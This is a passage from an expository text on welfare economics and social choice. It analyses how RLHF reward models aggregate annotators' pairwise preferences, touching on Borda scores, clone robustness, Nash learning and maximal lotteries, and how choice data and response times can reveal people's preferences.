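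I think this answers the charge that representative consumers routinely get welfare backwards, but not the objection that they usually don't exist. For one to exist however income is distributed, total purchases must stay the same when a dollar moves from one person to another. Everyone would then have to spend an extra dollar in the same way, which is very implausible. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) traces this result to work by Antonelli in 1886 and Gorman in 1953. Holding the distribution of income fixed helps, but Jerison finds that even then, with three or more goods, slight changes in people's tastes usually leave no consumer who fits the totals exactly.

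*Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) examines models in which the quantity each person buys changes linearly with prices until it reaches zero. Different people stop buying different goods, so their combined purchases generally don't match those of any single consumer.

*Beyond the Mean* (2024) points out that even when a representative fits the data on average purchases, those data alone can't show whether its preferences reflect people's welfare. A representative that never contradicts a preference everyone shares may still be a poor guide to welfare when people disagree. Jerison notes that its preferences give more weight to richer people because they consume more.

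## Reward models trained on pooled human comparisons

AI developers also replace a population with one imaginary chooser. To train a chatbot, they collect comparisons from many people and fit a reward model, which gives each possible response to a prompt a single score. The chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

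1. People known as annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers pool these choices and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. If r is the score, the model predicts that response x beats response y with probability F(r(x) − r(y)), where F is the logistic function.
3. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

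In an ideal version of the third step, Halpern and colleagues explain, the trained language model gives each response a probability proportional to

its original probability × e^(β × r),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.31. The higher-scoring one becomes about 1.4 times as likely as the other if β is 1, but more than 20 times as likely if β is 10. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on what the chatbot writes. A popular variant called direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but aims for the same result.

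### Why the scores follow Borda

When annotators disagree, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score under ideal conditions. These are that comparisons are unlimited and that the fit can adjust each response's score independently.

For a given prompt, let P(x, y) be the fraction of annotators who choose x over y. Each comparison uses two responses drawn independently from the same pool. The Borda score of x is the average of P(x, y) over responses y drawn from that pool, with P(x, x) set to 1/2.

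The fit maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choices. Consider what happens to the comparisons between x and y if r(x) rises slightly. The fit improves for the fraction P(x, y) who chose x, at a rate of 1 − F(r(x) − r(y)). It worsens for the others, at a rate of F(r(x) − r(y)). The net effect is

P(x, y) × (1 − F(r(x) − r(y))) − (1 − P(x, y)) × F(r(x) − r(y)) = P(x, y) − F(r(x) − r(y)).

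At the best fit, these effects must average zero over y, since otherwise a small change in r(x) would improve the fit. So for every response x,

the average over y of F(r(x) − r(y)) = the average over y of P(x, y) = the Borda score of x.

Let f(t) be the average over y of F(t − r(y)), which increases with t because F does. The Borda score of x equals f(r(x)), so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

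The proof holds even if annotators disagree and the Bradley-Terry model describes them incorrectly. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later applied the result to RLHF. Developers often add a penalty on large scores, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the order of the scores still follows average win rates.

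In the 60/40 population, 60 people rank B, A, C and 40 rank A, C, B. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.24 for C. A scores higher than B, although 60% of people prefer B to A.

| Comparison | How often the first option really wins | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 100% | 82% |
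| B against C | 60% | 78% |

The model's predictions are wrong for every pair, but each option's average win rate is right. A wins 70% of its comparisons both in reality and in the model.

The order also depends on the pool of responses. If a fraction c of the pool is C, then A's Borda score minus B's is

0.4c − 0.1(1 − c),

which is positive only when c is above one fifth. If the language model writes C less often than that, B gets the higher score. The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on how often annotators happened to see C.

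Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. The comparisons were between answers to a question about the model's favourite colour, with red as A, blue as B and green as C. After RLHF, the model answered red almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it answered blue almost every time.

Developers sometimes reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, which puts B first. But the majority vote discards how many annotators disagreed, so a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous one.

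### Queries with more than two responses

The Borda result applies to comparisons between two responses. Asking annotators to pick from more than two brings back the red bus/blue bus problem, as Xu and colleagues showed in an early demonstration. Suppose 60% of people prefer either of two near-identical responses to a rival, and 40% prefer the rival. If annotators see all three, the similar responses get 30% of choices each and the rival gets 40%. The Luce model fits these shares exactly by scoring the rival about 0.29 above the others. If annotators had seen the rival with only one of the similar responses, the model would have scored the rival about 0.41 below it.

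Xu and colleagues also tested this with real reward models. Their main prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators by choosing its favourite response. The researchers told it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question the other 70%. It chose an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, regardless of how many responses it was given. The researchers then trained reward models on 800 queries in each of two formats and tested them on new pairs.

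| | Two responses per query | Four responses per query |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in each training query | One by GPT-3.5, one by GPT-4 | One by GPT-3.5, three by GPT-4 |
| How often the reward model predicted the simulated choice | About 70% | Less than 50% |
| Whose answers usually scored higher | GPT-4's | GPT-3.5's |

With four responses, the single GPT-3.5 answer got about 30% of choices, while the three GPT-4 answers got about 23% each. Two-response queries, the usual format for training reward models, did not fail this way. The experiment shows that offering more responses per query can distort a real reward model, but simulated choices about a question like this one can't show how often that happens with deployed chatbots.

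Xu and colleagues' theory explains why pairs are safer here. Suppose there are two kinds of response, and each person likes one kind and doesn't care which example of it they get. With enough data, the reward model favours the less popular kind if the popular kind's average share of the responses on menus with both kinds is larger than the share of people who like it. A pair with both kinds has one of each, so the majority's favourite wins. But if 80% of the language model's responses are of the popular kind, they fill an average of about 66% of the places on menus of four with both kinds, and a 60% majority loses. A language model that already writes mostly what people like is therefore more likely to cause the failure.

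Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a long menu into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. If the conversion only records that the chosen response beat each of the others, it doesn't fix their three-response example, because the rival would beat each similar response in 40% of queries and lose to it in only 30%. Full rankings would fix the example, because 60% of annotators would rank both similar responses above the rival.

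Two less common training methods can fail even when people compare pairs of responses. One, inclusive learning, scores each response by the language model's probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible phrasings, and 40% prefer an idea that has 100. Training makes each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. But the other idea has ten times as many phrasings, so the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which have more possible paraphrases.

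### Near-duplicate responses

Paraphrases can also distort a standard reward model by changing the pool of responses. Suppose a pool for the 60/40 population contains ten responses, one C and nine versions of A or B. C is only 10% of the pool, so B scores higher than A. Adding two paraphrases of C raises its share to 3 in 12, or 25%, and A then scores higher than B.

Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce such near-duplicates when they reword or reorder the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate barely changes the other answers' scores and the duplicate gets almost the same score as the original. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit is not robust in this sense.

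Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

In their illustration, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a fourth response close to the third reduces the first two to 34% and 24%. The third falls to 2.5% and the fourth gets 39.5%, so together they have 42%, only slightly more than the third had alone.

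Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest at first, but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. The weighted version gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers say that this case doesn't show how common the problem is, and that real answers to such a prompt may not divide neatly into topics.

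The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. The guarantee also assumes that people barely care which of two similar responses they get, which may be false when a small edit introduces an obvious mistake. In the 60/40 population, everyone prefers A to C. Suppose C is A with such a mistake, so the method gives A and C a weight of one quarter each and B a weight of one half. A still has a higher weighted win rate than B, 57.5% to 55%. The method therefore limits the influence of duplicates, but it doesn't make the scores follow the majority.

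### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every response has its own free score, the fit can't reverse a preference that everyone shares, because a response that everyone ranks above another also has a higher Borda score. But a real reward model has to score responses that annotators never saw, so it calculates scores from features of the text. It uses the same parameters for every response, so changing one score changes others.

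In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this restriction can make a reward model rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. Their result covers linear reward models, which score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features. It applies to the Bradley-Terry fit and to a broad family of other ways of penalising wrong predictions.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) finds that such a failure can occur with only one annotator and three responses if there is a limit on the size of the weights. For example, suppose the score is

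w₁ × detail + w₂ × clarity,

and w₁² + w₂² can't exceed 1. Everyone cares equally about detail and clarity, so they all rank the responses X, Y, Z.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Sum of the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.92 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about 0.96 on detail and 0.27 on clarity, which wrongly ranks Z above Y. Equal weights of 0.71 would rank all three correctly but fit worse overall. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and a large weight on detail lets the model predict both more confidently. Y and Z are so alike that reversing their order barely worsens the fit.

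A looser limit would fix this example. The paper also shows that with no limit, three responses are safe if their features don't lie on a straight line and the best fit has finite scores. Ge and colleagues' result shows that larger sets of responses can still fail.

Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed the failure can also occur in more flexible reward models. Training changes only the final weights in a fixed linear model, but developers often train the features too. None of these results establishes how often the failure happens, and complete unanimity among annotators is uncommon. Halpern and colleagues think the result matters because every standard voting rule respects unanimity, so a reward model that doesn't fails to reflect the clearest possible agreement.

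One possible repair is to reweight the comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, report that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to do this that makes the fit respect both unanimous preferences and a majority ranking. Another possible repair, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), is to treat unanimous preferences as constraints on the scores. One version also follows the majority ranking whenever there is no cycle, but it may fail to put a Condorcet winner first if the other responses form a cycle. A second version also puts the Condorcet winner first in that case.

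Richer features can't solve the problem of majority cycles. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. To match these majorities, x must score ln 2, or about 0.69, above y, y must score the same amount above z, and z the same amount above x. Those gaps would add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

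Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into information that its features miss and disagreement that no single score can fit. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but increase the second by revealing more cycles. In experiments with real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But if a richer set of features contains the old ones, the model can be fitted without using the additions, so its best possible fit can't be worse. The higher error with more features must therefore come from restrictions on the fit or from the difficulty of training it.

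### How much mean utility a score can lose

The reversal in the 60/40 population is a failure only if developers want to follow the majority. If they want to maximise mean utility, A may be the right choice, but choice shares can't establish that, as explained earlier.

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the result can be. They assume that everyone's utility from each response is between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with precision η. They then divide the highest possible mean utility by the mean utility that a method achieves. A ratio of 1 is perfect. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary, for large η the worst-case ratios are:

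- For RLHF without the penalty on drifting, at least about η, growing no faster than η².
- For any method that uses one comparison per annotator, at least about η/2.
- For an alternative called Nash learning, at most about η/2, which is therefore the best possible guarantee.

At η = 20, for example, RLHF could achieve only about a twentieth of the highest mean utility or less, while Nash learning would achieve at least about a tenth. The guarantees get worse as people choose more precisely, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. These bounds are for the worst populations and, for RLHF, the worst selection of pairs to compare, so they don't predict what happens with a typical prompt.

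### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts how often people would choose one response over another, rather than reducing the comparisons to scores. It trains the language model to do as well as possible against any competitor. In practice, the language model plays against versions of itself. Each writes a response, and the one people would be more likely to prefer wins.

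For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty on drifting, the solution is a maximal lottery. Let M(x, y) be the fraction of people who prefer x to y minus the fraction who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other lottery beats it on average, meaning that the average of M(x, y) is at least zero when x is drawn from the maximal lottery and y from any other lottery.

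A maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. If three options form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier budget example, A beats B by 40 points, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10, so A, B and C get probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Against a competitor that always picks A, the lottery loses by 40 points when it draws B and wins by 10 when it draws C. Since C is four times as likely as B, the lottery breaks even on average.

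Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second copy of Gemma 2 with a method of this kind. It answered blue almost every time, with or without green in the data. When the three colours formed a majority cycle, it answered each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained with RLHF always answered green.

Nash learning thus corrects the reversal of the majority and the arbitrary choice within a cycle. It also handles exact duplicates, which share the original's probability. Near-duplicates can still cause sudden changes. Suppose A, B and C each have a probability of one third, and someone adds a new version of A. If 51% of people prefer it to the original and it does equally well against B and C, it takes A's entire third. This is harmless if the two versions are practically the same, but it means the method isn't robust to approximate clones in Procaccia and colleagues' sense.

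Another weakness is that the lottery can choose a response less often when people come to like it more. In the delegates' cycle, for instance, raising A's margin over B makes the lottery choose C more often and A less often. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the differences between maximal lotteries and the Borda rule, which never penalises a response for rising in someone's ranking.

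Nash learning also chooses B in the 60/40 population, no matter how much more the minority cares. It has the best possible worst-case welfare guarantee, but it can do worse than RLHF for some populations. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also doubt whether choices between pairs of responses fully reveal what people want. They give the example of an answer that suits a comedy show but not a professional conversation.

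### Answering in proportion to support

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, both Nash learning and RLHF without the drift penalty always give the first. Both switch completely if two people in a hundred change their minds. Kim and colleagues object that this leaves almost half the population unrepresented and makes the result too sensitive to small errors or deliberate manipulation.

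One proposal is to give each response a probability that reflects how many people rank it first. Pairwise data alone isn't enough to make these probabilities exactly proportional. Every pair splits evenly if half of people rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, and also if half rank B, A, C and the other half rank C, A, B. Nobody ranks B first in the first population, but half do in the second.

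Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the comparisons, and choose probabilities that guarantee each group at least some fraction of its share. An adjustable setting moves the method closer to choosing the Condorcet winner. Sometimes the comparisons are enough to determine the shares exactly. An option's share of first choices can't be larger than its lowest win rate against any rival. In the 60/40 population, these limits are 40% for A, 60% for B and 0% for C. They add up to 100%, so each must be the true share.

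When each answer goes to a random user, answering in proportion to users' first choices gives fewer people their favourite than always giving the most popular answer. If 60% of users prefer B and 40% prefer A, a chatbot that gives B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of giving a user their favourite. If it always gives B, the chance is 60%. The reasons for answering proportionally therefore have to be fairness, variety or resistance to manipulation, and they are stronger for political commentary than for questions with a correct answer. Kim and colleagues' version also uses only people's first choices, so it may often give an answer that most people dislike.

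Another approach is to fit several reward models, one for each group of annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need to identify the groups. It finds a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' overall choices. Each model gives consistent rankings, and the set preserves the annotators' disagreement.

### When one score is enough

The main defence of a single score is that it works well when annotators largely agree, and Halpern and colleagues accept that it has succeeded on such tasks. If people share the same scores and their choices differ only through Bradley-Terry noise, the model is correct, and a flexible enough fit recovers those scores given enough data. A single score is also practical because it combines separate judgements from many people and extends them to responses that nobody has compared.

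How much agreement is enough depends on the number of responses. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking of m responses and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Someone who prefers A to B can give A an advantage of up to m − 1 comparisons, by ranking A first and B last. Someone who prefers B gives it an advantage of at least one. With a free score for each response, the fit is therefore certain to put B above A if the fraction of people who prefer B is greater than

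(m − 1)/m.

With three responses, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons won't reverse a preference between two of them if more than two thirds of people share it. With ten responses, the majority has to exceed 90% to guarantee this. Smaller majorities' preferences are also preserved if the people on each side rank the other responses in similar places.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that disagreement can matter, but it doesn't show how often disagreement reverses a majority. In the earlier study of harm ratings, majority verdicts depended on who was on the panel, and Dong and colleagues found disagreement in real preferences that no single score could represent. Halpern and colleagues write in their survey that judgements diverge across backgrounds and cultures in many contexts, but they give no overall rate of disagreement.

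Even with a reliable rate, developers could not tell whether a single score is safe, because the same rate could come from noise around a shared ranking or from a stable minority. A single score can rank the responses correctly if the cause is noise, but may reverse the majority's ranking if the cause is a stable minority.

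## Which definitions and data reveal what people prefer

Under the classical definition, a person prefers whichever of two options they choose more than half of the time when nothing else is available. This definition ignores longer menus, so a decoy that reverses the person's choice doesn't change which option counts as preferred. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a definition that uses every menu. Under theirs, B is better than A for a person if the person never chooses A from any menu that contains B.

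Suppose someone chooses B when offered only A and B, but chooses A when the menu also contains D, a decoy that A dominates. They never choose D. By Bernheim and Rangel's definition, A and B are both better than D, which nobody doubted, but neither is better than the other, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

The definition leaves these gaps, but it never produces a cycle if the data include a choice from every menu. If A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the person couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three, because they never choose an option when a better one is available. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and chooses A from all three. A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C are unranked, because the person chooses each of them at least once when the other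 is available.

The definition also never counts anything on a menu as better than an option the person has chosen from it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other definition with this property ranks more pairs. They give the example of a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is available, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing might be best for this shopper, or thirty flavours might have been overwhelming. The choices fit both explanations, so the definition doesn't rank the jam against buying nothing.

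The definition works best when inconsistencies are small and systematic. Suppose the most someone will pay for a bottle of wine varies between $18 and $22, depending on an arbitrary number they have just heard. They never choose $17 over the bottle, or the bottle over $23. The definition therefore ranks the bottle above $17 and below $23, and leaves it unranked only against amounts between $18 and $22.

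Random noise is a bigger problem, because under this definition one stray choice leaves a pair unranked. Someone who chooses B over A 99% of the time has a 63% chance of choosing A at least once in 100 tries, and the chance grows the longer an analyst watches. For a population, the analyst would have to apply the definition to each person separately. If 45 people in 100 never choose A when B is available, 35 never choose B when A is available, and 20 have chosen each at least once, then anywhere from 45 to 65 people might prefer B, so the analyst can't tell whether a majority does.

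An analyst can rank more pairs by leaving out choices that seem a poor guide to preferences, such as those made while confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if the analyst gives reasons and keeps at least one choice from every menu. An analyst could therefore discard a choice someone made after seeing a misleading advert, if the person also chose from the same menu without the advert. The same rule prevents the analyst from discarding all choices from menus that contain a decoy.

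### Modelling how people choose

Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, object that this approach is incomplete by design. An analyst could watch someone choose from every possible menu and still not know their full ranking. They propose a model of how people choose, in which a person sorts the options into categories, ignores any category that looks worse than another, and picks their favorite of the remaining options. A visitor with a long list of restaurants may decide on Italian food and pick the best Italian place, yet choose a Mexican restaurant over it if those are the only two nearby.

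This model gives a complete ranking in the decoy example. When D is on the menu, the person treats A and D as a category that looks better than B, so they drop B and choose A over D. With only two options, there is nothing to categorise, so choices from pairs reveal preferences directly. The ranking from best to worst is therefore B, A, D. This depends on the assumption that people don't simplify choices between two options. Simonson's battery experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because an out-of-stock battery reversed such a choice.

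Manzini and Mariotti tested their model by having people choose from every possible menu drawn from four schedules of payments over time. Choices from pairs alone could have formed only 64 patterns, compared with more than 20,000 for choices from all menus. Most people's choices didn't fit any fixed ranking, mainly because their choices from larger menus didn't follow from their choices from pairs.

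But a large majority satisfied a weaker condition that the model implies. If someone chooses B over A both from the pair and from a large menu, they don't choose A from a menu of intermediate size that also contains B. This doesn't prove that people were categorising, since, as Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge, a rival model in which people consider only options they can justify to themselves implies the same condition. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), they make the general case for judging people's welfare with a model of how they choose, and examine some problems with doing so.

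*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2011) shows that inferring preferences without a model can produce a wrong answer as well as an incomplete one. In its example, a shopper ranks four products W, X, Y, Z and looks only at a supermarket's first aisle. Each aisle holds two products, and X and Z come in boxes too big to share one. The shop puts Y and Z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and puts W there only if room remains after placing everything else.

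This shopper never buys X when Z is in stock, because X is then in the second aisle. If the shop has only X and Z, they buy Z. Z is therefore better than X by Bernheim and Rangel's definition, even though the shopper prefers X.

Masatlioglu and colleagues recover the shopper's true preference order by assuming that removing a product the shopper hasn't noticed doesn't affect which others they notice. If removing a product changes what the shopper buys, they must have noticed it and preferred what they bought before it was removed. With all four products in stock, they buy Y. If Z sells out, X moves to the first aisle and they buy X, so they prefer Y to Z. If Y then sells out too, they buy W, so they prefer X to Y, and therefore X to Z.

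In such cases, as Masatlioglu and colleagues note, Bernheim and Rangel accept that an analyst who knows that someone misperceived the menu should take this into account. But sales records don't usually contain that information, and a model of attention is one way to infer it.

Different models can also lead to different conclusions from the same choices. In the decoy example, removing D changes the person's choice from A to B, so under the attention model they prefer A to D. The model doesn't reveal any other preference, because they might prefer A to B but overlook A when D is absent, or prefer B to A but overlook B when D is present. Bernheim and Rangel's definition ranks two pairs, and the categorising model ranks all three.

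Some critics doubt that people always have a hidden ranking to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the common practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences behind them. Thoma (2021) summarises Sugden as objecting to problematic notions of latent preference and inner rational agency. A model that assumes people have a ranking before they choose will produce one even if they form their preferences only while choosing, as experiments on context effects sometimes suggest.

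### What shares from every menu leave open

Even if everyone has a fixed ranking, choice shares may not reveal how many people hold each one. Shares from every menu are enough with three options, but not always with four. Consider two populations:

- Half rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C.
- Half rank A, B, D, C and half rank B, A, C, D.

In both populations, half of the people choose A and half choose B whenever both are available. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. When neither is available, half choose C and half choose D. The shares therefore show that half of the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same people.

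Caradonna and Turansick (2026) prove in *Identification in Stochastic Choice* that two populations give identical shares on every menu if and only if a series of swaps, applied to fractions of the population, turns one into the other. In each swap, two people whose top few options are the same, though perhaps in a different order, exchange the lower parts of their rankings. The shares stay the same because choices from a menu with any of the top options depend only on the upper parts, and choices from any other menu depend only on the lower parts.

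In the main example, a city's voters compare high-speed rail (A), buses (B), a congestion charge (C) and bike lanes (D). Of these voters, 25% rank the options ABCD, 25% BADC, 37.5% ABDC and 12.5% BACD. Suppose the city wants to know the size of the third group, the suburban commuters. The true figure is 37.5%, but the choice shares are compatible with anything from 25% to 62.5%. A swap that removes voters from the third group must remove equally many from the fourth, so the third group can lose at most 12.5% of the population. The opposite swap can add at most 25% to the third group, because that uses up both of the first two groups.

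These swaps don't affect the majority between any two options, because that majority is a choice share from a menu of two. But they can change how many voters with one preference also hold another. In every version of the city, 62.5% of voters prefer rail to buses, but the proportion of those voters who prefer the congestion charge to bike lanes could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, explain which other facts the shares determine, including how many people rank an option in each position. With three options, finding these numbers takes only the subtraction already used for the 40/35/25 population, where 65 people rank B second. With more options, the calculation alternately subtracts and adds shares from larger menus.

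The shares also show how many people prefer one menu to another. If two menus have no options in common, an analyst can combine them and count how many people choose an option from each. In the city, 62.5% of voters choose rail from the full menu, so 62.5% would rather have a menu of rail and bike lanes than one of buses and the congestion charge.

Sher and colleagues calculate bounds for anything the choice shares don't determine. Four options have 24 possible rankings, each held by an unknown fraction of people. Every choice share is the sum of some of these fractions, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the smallest and largest values of any fraction that are consistent with all the shares. This works even if the data cover only some menus, though the bounds may then be wider. The number of unknown fractions grows quickly with the number of options, to more than 3.6 million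 for ten.

Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds, but some natural ones don't identify a single distribution of rankings. Sher and colleagues assume that everyone wants more of each measured characteristic of a product, yet the distribution still isn't determined if there are four or more products that don't dominate one another. If the options have a natural order, such as from cheapest to most expensive, a rule by Caradonna and Turansick always selects exactly one of the distributions that fit the data. The rule makes results comparable between studies, but it isn't evidence that the selected distribution is the true one.

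### Asking the same person more than once

Sher and colleagues show that recording the same people's choices from different menus solves the problem. To distinguish the first pair of populations above, it is enough to ask each person to choose between A and B and also between C and D. Everyone who chooses A also chooses C in the first population and D in the second.

| Data from each person | What they can add to one choice from a pair | What the inference assumes |
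|---|---|---|
| One choice from three options | Differences between some populations whose pairs look identical | The third option doesn't change how a person compares the other two |
| Choices from different pairs | Which tastes go together | Each choice reflects a lasting taste |
| The same choice, repeated | How much disagreement is lasting | Earlier answers don't influence later ones |
| A choice with "no preference" allowed | How many people have no preference | People use that answer sincerely |
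| A choice and how long it took | Sometimes, which option has the higher average utility | People decide faster when the difference in utility is larger |

Choices from all three options can distinguish some populations that choices from pairs cannot. In the earlier population, half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so every pair splits evenly but nobody chooses B from the full menu. If everyone chose at random, every pair would also split evenly, but B would get a third of the choices from the full menu. B would also get a third if all six possible rankings were equally common, so these shares can't always distinguish random choice from a mixture of fixed tastes.

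Asking people the same question more than once can distinguish fixed differences in taste from random variation in each person's choices, because people with fixed tastes always give the same answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) measures lasting disagreement by comparing how often two people answer a question differently with how often one person answers it differently when asked again. If everyone chooses A with the same probability, the two rates are equal and none of the disagreement is lasting.

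Two answers per person may still not reveal which option most people prefer. In the earlier population, 60% of people prefer B by 1 and 40% prefer A by 3, so at a precision of η = 1 the first group chooses B 73.1% of the time and the second 4.7% of the time. In another population, 40% of people choose B 86.8% of the time and the rest choose it 18.4% of the time. Most people prefer B in the first population and A in the second, but in both, B gets 45.8% of choices and people repeat their answers equally often. A third answer from each person would distinguish the populations, because 23.4% of people would choose B all three times in the first and 26.5% in the second.

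Ranking options by mean utility can take many more answers. Aiyer and Shao (2026) study this in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, for people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known precision. As explained earlier, one comparison per person can give the wrong order however many people take part. Repeated comparisons by the same person give more information about how strongly that person feels.

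The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their answers, limit it to the possible range, and average over people. But the limit biases the estimates for people with very strong preferences, because it cuts off those that are too high and keeps those that are too low. Aiyer and Shao show that if the smallest gap in mean utility is ten times smaller, this method can need on the order of 100 times as many comparisons per person. Better methods need only a fixed number of additional comparisons per person, and no method can improve on that rate.

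One of the better methods replaces the usual estimate with a difference of two sums. If someone chooses B three times out of four, their estimated preference for B is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.83,

divided by the precision. If they choose B all four times, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08, divided by the precision, where the usual formula without a limit would give infinity. As the number of comparisons per person grows, the average of these estimates quickly approaches the true mean difference.

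"Quickly" depends on how precisely people choose. At η = 3, the same 60/40 population gives B 57% of the choices, although A has the higher mean utility. Even with unlimited people, this method would need about 50 comparisons from each to put A ahead. A's supporters choose it nearly every time, so a short series of answers can't show whether their preference is strong or extremely strong. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods varies the number of comparisons per person at random, so a few people answer many times but the average doesn't grow as the gap shrinks.

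Existing datasets fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. By January 2024 it had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes covered different questions. The method also works only if the analyst already knows the precision, which choices alone don't reveal. People may remember their earlier answers, which would make their preferences look stronger than they are.

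### When people must pick one

Most comparisons of AI responses require an answer even from people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show what this hides. An even split between A and B could come from any of three populations:

- Everyone has slight, changeable preferences and chooses each option half of the time.
- Half of the people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- Nobody has a preference, and everyone picks at random because they have to answer.

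Repeating the question identifies the second population but can't separate the first from the third, because people in both are equally inconsistent. Allowing people to say that they have no preference identifies the third but can't separate the other two. An analyst needs both kinds of data to tell all three apart. A developer might then average out the noise in the first population, personalise responses in the second and ask for more information in the third. In simulations where forced choices produced the same shares in all three populations, a rule that used only those choices picked the right action little more often than chance.

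Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either option, so forced choices still show which option has more support. But forced choices can put the wrong option ahead if those people tend to pick the first response on the screen. Suppose 30% of people prefer B, 20% prefer A, and the other 50% have no preference but pick A 70% of the time because it comes first. A gets 20 + 35 = 55% of the choices, although people with a preference favour B by three to two. Randomising the order would give B 55% of the choices, but wouldn't reveal that half of the population has no preference.

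### Using response times

Lopsided noise can make someone choose A more often even when B has the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can sometimes rule this out. They assume that a person chooses faster on occasions when they perceive a larger difference in utility. Many experiments support this, with tasks ranging from judging which of two numbers is larger to choosing a favourite colour.

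Suppose someone chooses A with probability p, which is more than half. Let F_A(t) be the fraction of their choices of A that take no longer than t, and define F_B(t) in the same way. A has at least as high an average utility as B if

F_B(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × F_A(t) for every time t.

The condition requires the person to make at least as many choices of A as of B within any time limit. If they choose A 90% of the time, the condition fails only if their few choices of B are unusually fast. If they choose A barely more than half the time, it holds only if their choices of B are generally slower than their choices of A.

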